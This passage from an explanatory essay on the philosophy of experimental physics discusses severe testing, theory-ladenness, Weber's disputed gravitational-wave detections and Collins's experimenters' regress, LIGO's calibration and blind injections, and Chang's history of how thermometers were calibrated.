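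His more detailed example is a device that fires electrons spinning mostly in one direction. Physicists had known since 1957 that the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, treats left and right differently in some processes. In the 1970s, physicists at Stanford used the device to test whether the same is true of neutral currents, which affect electrons as well as neutrinos. They needed electrons that behaved predictably enough to reveal a tiny effect of these currents, but they weren't testing whether electrons exist, and they could build the device without agreeing on every detail of what an electron is.

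According to *Explaining the success of science*, van Fraassen and Laudan were not persuaded. Experimenters design and calibrate their apparatus until it gives consistent results, so the consistency is no mystery. This is a reasonable explanation of why an electron gun works in the laboratory that built it, but a less convincing one of why electron beams are also useful in experiments that nobody had in mind when designing the gun.

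Mayo (2023), in *Philosophy of Scientific Experiment*, asks the harder question of whether Hacking blurs the difference between a real effect and a real entity. The spraying shows that something changes the ball's charge predictably, but it takes more theory to conclude that this something is a particle with a definite mass and spin.

Hacking's friend was searching for isolated quarks, which would give the ball a charge one-third or two-thirds that of an electron. William Fairbank's group at Stanford reported such charges in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but nobody has confirmed them. So experimenters can handle electrons reliably and still get a wrong answer to the question they are using the electrons to investigate.

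### Testing for one error at a time

Mayo's contribution to the new experimentalism was an account of when a result is good evidence for a claim. A claim passes a severe test only if the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have given a result that fit it less well if the claim were false.

Suppose that physicists timing neutrinos measure the delay in a cable and get 3 nanoseconds, with a standard error of 10. They can claim with confidence that the delay is less than 50 nanoseconds, because the reading tests that claim severely. A delay of 50 or more would have given a higher reading more than 99.999% of the time. They can't be as confident that the delay is less than 5 nanoseconds, because the reading hardly tests that claim. A delay of exactly 5 would have given a higher reading only about 58% of the time.

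This offers a way to deal with Duhem's problem. If physicists can show by separate tests that all the auxiliary assumptions behind a failed prediction are true, the hypothesis must be false. They can measure the delay in a cable without knowing whether neutrinos can travel faster than light. They also don't need to assign relativity a prior probability, and Mayo regards this as a large advantage over the Bayesian approach.

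Mayo gives randomised trials as one example of inference that doesn't depend on the theory under test. In a hypothetical trial, a doctor draws lots to decide which four of eight people with the same illness get a drug. Those four recover and the others don't. If the drug made no difference, the same four would have recovered anyway, and the draw happened to pick them. There are 70 ways to choose four people from eight, so the probability of that is 1 in 70. The calculation requires no theory of the illness or of how the drug works, but the draw must have been fair, and whoever recorded the recoveries must not have been influenced by knowing who had taken the drug.

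Every test has assumptions of this kind, so Duhem could reply that Mayo has only moved his problem. That is true, but the problem is usually smaller. Testing a cable involves far fewer assumptions than the original experiment, and physicists can check those assumptions, which are about pulses and clocks, with other equipment. A more serious difficulty is that physicists can test only for errors they have thought of. The OPERA team, for example, published its estimated uncertainty before it found the loose fibre.

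### Which theories can experimenters do without?

Hacking and Mayo agree that experiments are not theory-free. Hacking says whatever physics a microscopist relies on is independent of the cells or crystals under the lens. Mayo says experimenters need not assume the theory under test. Both therefore defend the weaker standard of independence from the theory under test, and Herschel's and Skaer's results meet it.

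Particle physics is less straightforward, because physicists use theory at nearly every stage of an experiment. In a 2013 account summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Koray Karaca distinguishes three kinds of theory. Background theories, such as quantum field theory, describe the general properties of particles and forces. Models describe particular particles. Phenomenological theories connect the models to quantities that an experiment can measure. An experiment can depend on some of these and not others, so Karaca thinks theory-ladenness ranges from weak to strong.

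His example of weak theory-ladenness is a series of experiments from the late 1960s and early 1970s. Physicists fired electrons at protons and recorded how many came out at each angle and energy. They summarised the results with quantities that didn't depend on any particular model of what a proton contains. More electrons than expected bounced far off course, which suggested that protons contain smaller things. The physicists still relied on well-tested theory about how electrons interact with electric charge.

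By contrast, the UA1 and UA2 detectors at CERN were strongly theory-laden in design. Physicists built them to look for the W and Z bosons, which carry the weak force, at the energies where the Standard Model predicted them. The model predicted a W mass of 82 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), with an uncertainty of 2.4. The two experiments measured 81 and 80 GeV, with uncertainties of 5 or more.

But the strong dependence on theory didn't guarantee this agreement. Physicists used the theory to decide where to look and what to look for, and they might have found nothing there. A strongly theory-laden experiment can therefore still contradict the theory that inspired it. Its drawback is that physicists may fail to record something the theory doesn't cover, as nearly happened with neutral currents, so weakly theory-laden experiments are better for finding surprises.

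### Small facts and large theories

Critics of the new experimentalism object that reliable local results aren't enough by themselves to choose between large theories. The discovery of CP violation shows why. CP symmetry is the idea that the laws of physics would stay the same if every particle were swapped for its antiparticle and left were swapped for right. In 1964 James Christenson and colleagues found that particles called long-lived neutral kaons sometimes decay into two pions, which CP symmetry seemed to forbid.

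Physicists proposed at least ten ways to save the symmetry. They suggested, for example, that an unseen particle had escaped from the decay, that the local surplus of matter over antimatter had affected it, that a "shadow" universe was interacting with this one, or that a basic principle of quantum mechanics was wrong. By the end of 1967 they had tested and rejected all ten. This is the procedure Mayo recommends, and it established that the symmetry is not exact.

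Experiments on kaons had shown that a symmetry was broken, but not why. In 1964 Lincoln Wolfenstein suggested that a new, extremely weak force was responsible. In 1973 Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa showed that the known weak force could break the symmetry by itself if there were six kinds of quark, at a time when physicists had evidence for only three. Both ideas fitted the kaon results for many years. Around 1999, experiments at Fermilab and CERN established a small difference between two kinds of kaon decay that Wolfenstein's force could not have produced. These experiments ruled out his theory, but physicists knew the difference was worth measuring because they had worked out what each theory predicted.

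Severe testing runs into the same difficulty. It is fairly easy to say what a measurement would probably have shown if a cable delay were more than 50 nanoseconds, but much harder to say what it would have shown if the Standard Model were false. Mayo criticised Bayesians for needing that second kind of probability. Severe tests avoid this difficulty by testing smaller claims, but then only the smaller claims pass. Mayo lists the tension between large theories and piecemeal testing among the field's open issues.

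### Theories that fit their own laboratories

In 1992 Hacking proposed a less comfortable explanation of why laboratory sciences are so stable. Experimenters can change almost anything in a laboratory, and he listed fifteen elements in three groups: ideas, such as theories and questions; things, such as instruments and the substance being studied; and marks, such as data and the methods for analysing them. Experimenters adjust all of these until they agree with one another. The theories are then true to the phenomena the instruments produce, and experimenters count something as a phenomenon only when theory can interpret the data. Hacking called the result a "curious tailor-made fit" and said mature laboratory sciences vindicate themselves.

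Hacking's 1992 view seems very different from his earlier argument that electrons are real because experimenters can spray them. Iseda argues in *Did Hacking Convert?* that the two views are compatible, because Hacking thought experimenters create phenomena but not the entities they use to create them. The photoelectric effect, for example, doesn't occur in a pure state until someone builds the equipment, but the electrons were already there. Still, the 1992 view gives theories much less support than most scientists would like. Hacking denied that their truth explains why they also work outside the laboratory.

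The Italian physicist Giacomo Morpurgo made this kind of adjustment when he looked for quarks with a modern version of Millikan's experiment. At first he measured charges of every size. He tinkered with the apparatus, and when he moved its metal plates further apart, he measured only whole units of charge. After some theoretical work on the apparatus, he decided that it was now working properly and reported that he had found no quarks. The sociologist of science Andrew Pickering took this as typical of a successful experiment, in which the apparatus, the theory of the apparatus and the theory of the phenomenon come to support one another.

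The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that Morpurgo had a better reason to distrust his first results. Experiments since Millikan's had strongly supported a basic unit of charge, so an apparatus that showed charges of every size failed to reproduce what physicists already knew. This is a good reason, although it means he was adjusting his apparatus partly to fit the earlier results. But he hadn't assumed he would find no quarks, and moving the plates didn't obviously prevent him from finding a charge of one-third.

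Meanwhile, Fairbank's group had also got its apparatus, theory and data to agree, and reported charges of one-third. Physicists couldn't accept both results, so a good fit inside one laboratory isn't enough. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, accepts that experimenters check their instruments using earlier procedures and tentative assumptions, but argues that later results can conflict with those assumptions and force revisions.

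Hacking's argument therefore implies that experiments are less independent of theory within a single laboratory than across laboratories. Einstein and de Haas stopped looking for errors when their measurement of the magnetised cylinder agreed with Einstein's theory. But they couldn't control what other physicists would find when they repeated the measurement, and the value physicists came to agree on contradicted the theory.

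## How can a new detector be trusted?

Repeating a measurement can expose a mistake only if people can tell who did it properly. If one laboratory reports an effect and another can't find it, the first may have mistaken noise for a signal, or the second may have built a bad instrument. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that experiments alone sometimes can't settle which happened. His main example was the search for gravitational waves, ripples in space and time that general relativity predicts.

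Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, says that he first made the argument in 1975 and later named it the experimenters' regress. It has four steps:

1. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the earth, physicists have to build a good detector and see what it records.
2. Building one takes skills that nobody can fully write down, so following the instructions doesn't guarantee a good detector.
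3. Physicists therefore have to judge a detector by whether it gives the right result.
4. The right result depends on whether detectable waves reach the earth, which is what they wanted to find out.

There is no regress if everyone already knows what the right result is. Collins also studied a physicist called Harrison, who struggled to build a powerful type of gas laser despite having experience and expert contacts. But everyone knew that such a laser could work and could tell when one did, Collins says in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, because it could vaporise concrete. By contrast, nobody had ever detected a gravitational wave, so a detector that recorded nothing might have been good or bad.

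Boyd discusses an earlier dispute of this kind. In the early 1660s, the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens put a tube of water in an air pump he had built. Ordinary water fell as he pumped out the air, but water from which he had already removed the dissolved air stayed up. Huygens took this as a sign of a good pump. Robert Boyle, whose design Huygens had modified, suspected a leak. Even after seeing the effect in London, Boyle objected that without a pressure gauge nobody could tell whether enough air remained to hold up three or four feet of water. Michael Nauenberg repeated the experiment in 2015 and estimated that the old pumps left more than 15% of normal air pressure, enough to support about five feet of water. Ordinary water fell anyway because gas bubbles escaped from it and pushed it down. So the effect was real, and Boyle's suspicion was reasonable. A gauge could have shown how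 much air remained without anyone first deciding what the water should do.

### Weber's bars

Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland built the first gravitational wave detectors. *The Search for Gravitational Waves* describes an aluminium bar of about a ton, hanging in a vacuum tank, with sensors that turned its vibrations into electrical signals. A strong enough wave would change how the bar vibrated. But heat also keeps a bar vibrating, so Weber looked for moments when the signals from two bars, placed far apart, both passed a threshold. His group estimated how many of these coincidences were due to chance by shifting one record in time against the other and counting again.

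In 1969 Weber reported coincidences between bars about 1,000 kilometres apart, in Maryland and at Argonne, near Chicago. The rate was about 1,000 times what physicists expected from general relativity. *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021) points out that signals of that size would have meant most of the Milky Way's mass had turned into gravitational waves. But Weber also reported that the signals varied as the earth turned relative to the stars, which a local disturbance would be unlikely to cause. James Levine, who helped build a detector at IBM, later said this was the main reason he and others tried to repeat the work.

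The groups that tried to confirm Weber's signals could not. According to Physics Today's *No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments* (1973), the IBM detector recorded no signals in 18 days and one at Bell Labs recorded none in three months. Groups in Moscow, Rochester, Munich and Glasgow also failed. *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016) says that by 1975 almost everyone in the field agreed that Weber had not detected gravitational waves.

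Weber blamed the other detectors. The IBM bar, for example, had a tenth the mass of his smallest working bar. Collins points out that physicists criticised all but one of the six main attempts to repeat Weber's experiment. Anyone who wanted to count these attempts against Weber had to decide that they were good enough to have detected the waves.

### Artificial pulses

Franklin, the philosopher and historian who studied Millikan's notebooks, thinks calibration gets physicists out of the regress. They give the instrument a surrogate signal, which is known and stands in for the unknown one, and check whether the instrument responds correctly. For example, an engineer can calibrate a device that measures leaks by attaching a canister that releases helium at a known rate. This assumes that the device responds to an unknown leak as it does to the canister. Collins thinks the same assumption about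 a voltmeter hardly counts as an assumption, because "a voltage is a voltage is a voltage!"

Nobody could supply a known gravitational wave, so Weber's critics sent sound pulses of known energy into their bars. Their detectors registered these pulses reliably, but Weber's did not. The detectors differed mainly in the mathematical method used to pick signals out of the noise. Weber admitted that the critics' method was better at finding short pulses, but thought his own was better at finding longer ones. He concluded that gravitational waves must come in longer pulses than most physicists expected. The critics then searched for longer pulses and tried Weber's method on their own data, and still found nothing.

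Weber had also suggested that a gravitational wave might release energy already stored in the bar, which would make the bar more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, an essay by Franklin, describes how Ronald Drever's group in Glasgow tested this. For two months they sent in pulses too weak to detect, and the bar never amplified one enough to be detected. They also sent in five equal pulses in a row, in case the first used up the stored energy, but the bar responded equally to all five.

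Drever's pulses were artificial too, so Weber could have replied that only a real wave releases the energy. Collins argues that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept artificial pulses as a test. Weber could even have rejected tests that use the gravity of rotating weights to pull on the bar, because an ordinary pull from nearby is not a wave.

Franklin concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the case is "not at all typical" of physics. In most experiments, he says, the surrogate is clearly adequate, and when its adequacy is in question, physicists work hard to establish it. So Collins is right that calibration didn't force Weber to give up. But Weber would have needed to explain why a bar that missed a pulse of sound would register a gravitational wave, and Drever had already tested one explanation.

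### Mistakes that anyone could check

Other evidence against Weber didn't depend on a surrogate. Richard Garwin, Levine's colleague at IBM, set it out in "Detection of gravity waves challenged," a letter published in *Physics Today* in December 1974.

David Douglass of the University of Rochester had found a mistake in the Maryland group's computer program. The program divided the data into records of 1,000 tenth-of-a-second slots. If one bar passed the threshold in the first or last slot of a record, the program counted a coincidence with the other bar's next signal, whenever that came. In one four-day stretch of data, this mistake had created nearly all the coincidences that Weber's group had attributed to a real effect. Weber replied that his group had quickly corrected the mistake, that other laboratories had made larger ones in analysing the same tape, and that the corrected rate agreed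 with his published data.

Weber had also reported an excess of coincidences between a Maryland bar and Douglass's bar in Rochester. It appeared at a delay of 1.2 seconds, as he expected, because he knew the Rochester clock was off by about that much. But one laboratory was using Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time, so the recordings were four hours apart. The excess was only 2.6 standard deviations, which chance can produce, especially if someone looks more than once. Weber answered that he had never formally claimed this result, and that he found an even larger excess after the corrections.

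Garwin also suspected that Weber's group had chosen thresholds that favoured a signal. Levine showed how much difference this could make using two streams of random numbers. He divided them into 40 segments and tried three thresholds for each stream, which gave nine combinations per segment. He kept whichever combination gave the most coincidences. Chance should have produced about 1,811 coincidences, with a standard deviation of about √1,811, or roughly 42. Levine got 258 more than that, an excess of

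258 ÷ 42 ≈ 6 standard deviations.

Physicists could check a clock or a computer program without knowing whether gravitational waves exist, so this part of the dispute avoids the regress. But the mistakes in Weber's analysis showed only that his evidence was poor. To conclude that there were no waves of the strength he claimed, physicists also had to trust the detectors that had recorded nothing.

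### What ended the dispute?

Collins thinks the experiments alone did not end the dispute. A physicist who detected nothing could conclude either that there were no waves or that they had run the experiment badly. Collins says Garwin was the first to state in print, without qualification, that Weber was wrong, and that this seemed to encourage others to do the same. He argues that the results left room for argument, and that certain scientists worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent. He says he isn't accusing Weber's critics of being irrational.

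Franklin thinks the critics simply had better evidence. They had exchanged data and programs, calibrated their detectors and tried Weber's own method. He also doubts that Garwin was so important. Garwin's experiment takes up about a quarter of a page in the 56-page published discussion of gravitational waves from a conference in Tel Aviv in June 1974. The page count may understate Garwin's influence, because Franklin later found that Weber's critics were much harsher in conversation than in print.

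Later events give Collins some support. In 1976 Weber published data in which the excess persisted across a range of thresholds, which addressed the charge that he had tuned them. Franklin reports that nobody tried to rebut this result. Physicists who had found so many problems in Weber's work had reason not to spend months on more of it, but they were relying on his reputation rather than a test of the new data.

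By 2016, when they wrote about the dispute together, Franklin and Collins agreed that scientists' acceptance of a result always has a social component. Collins granted that reasons like Franklin's are necessary to establish a new phenomenon, but denied that they are sufficient in deep disputes. He seems right if he means that such reasons don't logically prove a result, since Duhem showed that physicists can nearly always blame an auxiliary assumption, such as "this detector works." But that doesn't mean each side's reasons were equally good.

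### Franklin's strategies

Franklin has collected the kinds of reasons physicists give for trusting a result. Hacking described two strategies for microscopes, interfering with a specimen and comparing different instruments. Franklin's list in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds seven more.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Calibrate the instrument on something known | Checking that a new spectrometer shows the known wavelengths of light from hydrogen |
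| Look for a false signal that ought to appear | Mixing a substance with oil and checking that the oil's spectrum shows up too |
| Rule out other explanations | Attributing signals from Saturn to electric discharges in its rings, after excluding lightning, dust and faulty transmission |
| Use the pattern in the results | Trusting Galileo's telescope because a flaw in the lens wouldn't make spots near Jupiter behave like orbiting moons |
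| Explain the result with a well-supported theory | Identifying the W boson partly because its mass matched the prediction |
| Use an instrument based on a well-supported theory | Trusting an electron microscope because physicists understand electrons |
| Use statistics | Requiring a bump in a graph to be four standard deviations high before calling it a new particle |

Particle physicists originally required a bump of three standard deviations to claim a discovery. Chance produces a bump that large at about 0.27% of the points on a graph, so physicists who examined 1,000 points would expect two or three false discoveries. With four standard deviations, they would expect about 0.06.

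Franklin says these strategies give good reasons for belief but no guarantee. His Saturn example unintentionally illustrates this, because scientists have since traced the signals to lightning in Saturn's atmosphere. Some strategies also depend more than others on the theory under test. Matching the W boson's mass to a prediction relies on the theory that predicted the particle, while checking a spectrometer with hydrogen usually doesn't rely on the theory being tested.

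### Calibrating with the thing being measured

At the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, physicists can't fully separate calibration from measurement. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, argues that Franklin's supporters must therefore rethink their insistence that the two be independent. One of his examples is the mass of a particle called the top quark. Physicists use the best existing value to help calibrate the detectors, use the detectors to measure the mass more precisely, and then use the better value in a later calibration. They avoid circularity by never using a measurement's result to calibrate that same measurement. Perovic thinks they have good technical and theoretical reasons for this procedure, so Collins's regress doesn't follow.

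Boyd replies that the process began with values from the Tevatron, an older accelerator near Chicago, and doubts that physicists would have trusted the later rounds without this independent start. Her reply preserves much of Franklin's view, but the later rounds are less independent than the first, and a mistake that affected both accelerators could be hard to notice.

Boyd, following the philosopher Uljana Feest, also separates two problems. The first is Collins's circle, in which physicists judge a detector by its result and the result by the detector. A good surrogate signal breaks that circle. The second is a chain of calibrations, since someone had to measure the surrogate with another instrument, which also needed calibrating. On Boyd's view, the chain ends in provisional assumptions, as it did for the makers of early thermometers.

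### The fake signal of 2010

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, or LIGO, has one detector in Washington State and another in Louisiana. Each sends laser light along two four-kilometre arms at right angles, and a passing wave should change the arms' relative length by about a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. *Advanced LIGO* (2014) describes three ways of calibrating the current detectors, which physicists check against one another. In one, a second laser of up to two watts pushes on a mirror with its light. The force is at most

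2 × 2 watts ÷ (3 × 10⁸ metres per second) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ newtons,

roughly the weight of a millionth of a gram. Physicists can work out how far this moves the mirror and compare the distance with the detector's reading. The laser is a surrogate, and using it assumes that the detector responds in the same way whether light or a gravitational wave changes the distance between the mirrors.

LIGO also tested the people who analysed the data. A few members of the team had permission to add fake signals secretly, and everyone else knew they might. On 16 September 2010, LIGO's detectors recorded what looked like two black holes or neutron stars (extremely dense dead stars) spiralling together. According to LIGO, the analysts calculated that noise would produce such a signal only once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough.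 In March 2011 they opened a sealed envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

The secrecy countered two biases. According to a LIGO talk (2017), anyone hoping for a Nobel Prize had to remember that the signal might be fake, and anyone who suspected a fake had to remember that it might be real.

The analysts had found the signal, but some of their conclusions differed from the contents of the envelope. They had placed the signal in the wrong part of the sky and taken it for two black holes, when the injection team had meant to simulate a black hole and a neutron star. This disagreement exposed errors in the supposedly known answer. The team soon found that the injection software used an outdated model and had a sign error in the signal for one detector. When the analysts allowed for these faults, they recovered the right values.

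Hayama (2011) reports that a search for bursts of any shape didn't find the test signal significant, because noise could produce something similar about every three years. The successful search compared the data with shapes calculated in advance. The exercise therefore showed that LIGO's team could find a signal like the ones they expected, but it couldn't show that real waves would have the expected shapes.

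### The detection of 2015

On 14 September 2015, both detectors recorded a signal from two merging black holes. In LIGO's *New Territory*, one scientist recalls immediately assuming somebody had added a fake signal, but this time nobody had. LIGO also investigated whether someone could have inserted the signal without permission, for instance with the calibration laser.

The case for the detection was much stronger than Weber's. A search for bursts of any shape picked up the signal first, and two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart recorded closely matching shapes within a hundredth of a second. Physicists still had to assume that no common disturbance had affected both detectors and that their surrogates were adequate, and they relied on general relativity to identify the source. Collins could have objected to the surrogates, as he had with Weber's bars, because pushing a mirror with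 light isn't the same as sending a gravitational wave through the detector. But he would have needed some reason to think that the detector responds differently to the two.

Shells and Pebbles (2016), a blog on the history of science, called the detection a serious blow to the stronger forms of social constructivism, the view that social processes largely determine what counts as scientific knowledge. But the detection doesn't show why physicists rejected Weber's claims forty years earlier. LIGO and similar detectors are far more sensitive than Weber's bars, yet *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* reports that they have found no events of the size he claimed. That is better evidence than the detection that the physicists were right.

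Collins himself decided within days that the signal was "the real thing". But as a sociologist, he thinks he should explain why scientists believe in it without using its reality as part of the explanation. He also expects that physicists will now be able to judge from a detector's findings whether it works, as they can judge a laser by what it does.

Physicists have begun to use gravitational waves to check the detectors that record them. Nikhef's *Gravitational wave detectors use “autotune” for the first time* (2026) reports that physicists analysed waves from two black hole mergers, recorded in September 2024 and February 2025, with a new method for recovering signals from partly malfunctioning detectors. The method uses a wave's expected shape to find calibration errors. *Self-calibration of Networks of Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2020) notes that this approach works if general relativity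 is correct.

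## How were thermometers checked without a standard?

Physicists can calibrate LIGO by pushing a mirror with a laser because other instruments have already measured the laser's power. The makers of the first thermometers had no other instrument that measured temperature, so they couldn't check a reading against a known temperature.

The philosopher Hasok Chang analysed this difficulty in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) and called it the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives the problem in four steps:

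1. Someone wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. Nobody can observe X directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. To do this, they need a law, X = f(Y), that gives the temperature for each height.
4. To discover or test that law, they would need to know values of X as well as Y.

This resembles Collins's regress, but Weber and his critics disagreed about whether there was anything to detect, whereas thermometry started from everyone's agreement that some things are hotter than others.

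### Ranking hot and cold

People first judged temperature by touch. But if someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same basin of lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope, in which a fluid expands as it warms, shows the same level anywhere in the basin. It has no numerical scale, so it can rank things from cold to hot but can't show how much hotter one is than another.

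People trusted thermoscopes because the fluid usually rose when things felt hotter, and then used them to correct their sense of touch. Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, explains why this was reasonable. People knew touch was imperfect but had no reason to think it was wrong most of the time, and thermoscopes agreed with it in ordinary cases. When water in one basin felt hot to one hand and cold to the other, touch violated a rule that almost everyone accepts, that the same water can't be both hot and cold, while the thermoscope didn't. The thermoscope was therefore as good as touch in the cases where touch seemed reliable, and it also worked in cases where touch clearly failed.

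Caves are a harder case. They feel warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermoscope shows the reverse. The sensations don't contradict each other here, so anyone who believes the thermoscope over touch trusts it because of how it did in other cases.

### Water that wouldn't boil

To add numbers, makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman marked thermometers by a private standard. The NYU notes list some proposed fixed points, including melting butter, the heat of blood, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which someone could bear to hold a hand still. A thermoscope was enough to test these. If its level differed from one batch of melting butter to the next, butter could not serve as a fixed point.

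Boiling water became a common fixed point, but its temperature wasn't as steady as people now learn at school. Chang (2007), in *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, describes a thermometer from the 1750s, made by George III's instrument-maker, with two boiling points, one at about 204 °F, where water "begins to boyle", and another at 212 °F, where it "boyles vehemently". In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee to recommend fixed points.

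One of its members, the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc, had already tried to find the temperature of true boiling. He suspected that dissolved air made ordinary water bubble too soon, so he tried to remove it. In one trial, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), the water boiled steadily only when the oil bath around it reached 140 °C, though De Luc couldn't be sure the water was as hot as the oil. Putting a thermometer into the water would have let air back in, so he sealed one in first and then shook the flask for four weeks to drive out the air, rarely putting it down. This water reached 112.2 °C before it exploded into steam. University of Cambridge's *De Luc's work on boiling* concludes that by the end De Luc no longer knew what true boiling was.

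Later scientists found more variation. In the 1810s, Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 100 °C in a metal vessel but at 101.2 °C in a glass one. In 1869, Georg Krebs heated liquid water to an estimated 200 °C at normal pressure. Chang wondered whether these reports were mistakes like N-rays, so he tried some of the experiments himself. The boiling temperature varied by about 3 degrees between vessels, and after he removed the air from the water, it reached 108 or 109 °C before it exploded.

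As Chang points out, scientists discovered that water doesn't always boil at 100 °C by using thermometers whose makers had assumed that it does. To see how this is possible, suppose a maker writes "100" where the mercury stands in a boiling metal pot, and the same thermometer then reads 101.2 in a boiling glass flask. The maker can conclude that the water in the flask is hotter, because that requires only that mercury rises as it warms. An instrument's readings can therefore contradict an assumption used to build it.

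The committee's chairman, Henry Cavendish, recommended putting the thermometer in the steam rather than the water. This worked well. François Marcet found in 1842 that steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100 °C even when the water below it was above 105 °C. Around 1880, however, John Aitken discovered that steam can cool below its usual condensing temperature in dust-free air. The steam point had seemed fixed partly because ordinary air is dusty.

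### Which liquid is right?

Two fixed points are enough to mark 0 and 100 on a thermometer, but not the temperatures between them. Makers usually divided the space into equal degrees. Thermometers containing different liquids then disagreed, as these figures from Chang's book show:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

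De Luc tried to choose between the liquids by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of water at 0 °C and 100 °C, mixed without losing heat, should end up at 50 °C, so the best thermometer is the one that reads closest to 50. De Luc used a scale on which water boiled at 80. When he calculated that a mixture was at 40, mercury read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. He decided that nature had given us mercury "for making thermometers".

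His calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. Suppose instead that it needs 10% more heat per degree at 100 °C than at 0 °C, with a steady increase in between. The mixture's temperature t would then satisfy

t + 0.0005t² = 52.5,

which makes it about 51.2 °C. A thermometer that read 50 would be wrong.

De Luc's critics raised exactly this problem. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that mixtures were hotter than De Luc thought, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder. They could have settled the matter by measuring how much heat water takes to warm by one degree at different temperatures, but for that they needed a thermometer whose degrees they already knew to be equal. (The amount actually varies by only about 1%, so De Luc's assumption was nearly right. He had no way to know that.)

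### Regnault's demand for agreement

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that didn't require a theory of heat. If a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, then all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Chang calls this comparability. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass with one another and with an air thermometer, which measures temperature by the pressure of trapped air:

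| Air | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Mercury in green glass | Mercury in Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 150.30 | 150.15 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 251.85 | 251.44 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | – | – |

At 350 °C on the air thermometer, two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees, so they couldn't both be right. Regnault then compared air thermometers that contained air at different densities. They never differed by more than about 0.3 degrees, even near 340 °C. Not every gas was suitable, because a thermometer filled with an acid gas read almost 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer at about 320 °C. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100 °C.

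His apparatus included thin tubes of air whose temperature he had to measure, and he used mercury thermometers to do so. Chang defends this on the grounds that the tubes held little air, mercury thermometers agreed well at the low temperatures there, and the test was whether the final readings matched.

Regnault's test still assumed that a body has only one temperature at a time, which Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can prove. The test also might not have singled out one type of thermometer, since every type could have failed, or several could have passed and disagreed with one another. And a thermometer could pass without being accurate. A set of identical water thermometers would agree perfectly, but each would give the same reading at two different temperatures, because water shrinks as it warms from 0 °C to 4 °C and expands above that. Regnault made accidental passes less likely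 by varying the glass and the density of the air.

### A temperature that doesn't depend on air

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted to define temperature without referring to any particular substance. He used an imaginary engine described by the French engineer Sadi Carnot, which has no friction and wastes no heat. It takes heat Q₁ from a hot body, turns some of it into work, and passes the rest, Q₂, to a colder body. In 1854 Thomson defined the absolute temperatures of the two bodies by

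T₁ ÷ T₂ = Q₁ ÷ Q₂.

If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and passes on 300, the hot body's absolute temperature is 4/3 of the cold body's.

Nobody can build this engine. But the theory implied that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas, which obeys a simple gas law exactly, would show absolute temperature. Thomson therefore needed to know how far real gases depart from the ideal. He and James Joule forced gas through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would have stayed at the same temperature, but most real gases cool slightly, and Thomson and Joule used the amount of cooling to calculate corrections. According to the NYU notes, an air thermometer would read 20.03 °C at 20 °C on the new scale, and 299.59 °C at 300 °C.

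Joule and Thomson had to measure the cooling with ordinary thermometers, before they knew how to correct them. In 1887 Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier dealt with this circle in stages. They wrote the law for a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT,

where p is the pressure, v the volume, R a constant, T the absolute temperature, and φ the small fraction by which the gas departs from the ideal. For air, the results of Joule and Thomson gave

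φ = 0.001173 × (p ÷ p₀) × (T₀ ÷ T)³,

where p₀ is normal atmospheric pressure and T₀ the absolute temperature of melting ice. To calculate φ, someone already needs to know T. They can start with the uncorrected reading, use it to calculate φ, correct the reading, and then repeat the calculation with the corrected value.

A poor first guess does little harm because φ is so small. If the guess for T is wrong by 0.1%, φ is wrong by about 0.3%. Near the melting point of ice, φ is itself only about 0.1%, so the corrected temperature is wrong by roughly a thousandth of a degree. (The figure 0.001173 also came from experiments with uncorrected thermometers, so a complete correction would have to revise that too.)

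### Correcting a standard with itself

Chang calls this kind of process epistemic iteration. People start with an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. They used thermoscopes to correct judgments made by touch in this way, and they used thermometers calibrated with boiling water to find out how much the temperature of boiling water varies.

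A simple invented example shows how the numbers can settle down. Suppose a thermometer reads 100, and theory says that the reading is too low by 1% of the true value. The true value T therefore satisfies

T = 100 + 0.01 × T.

T is not yet known, so the user starts with the reading, 100. One per cent of 100 is 1, and adding that to the reading gives 101. One per cent of 101 is 1.01, which added to the reading gives 101.01, and the next round gives 101.0101. Each error is a hundredth of the one before. Starting from a poor guess of 50 would give 100.5, then 101.005, and would converge on the same value.

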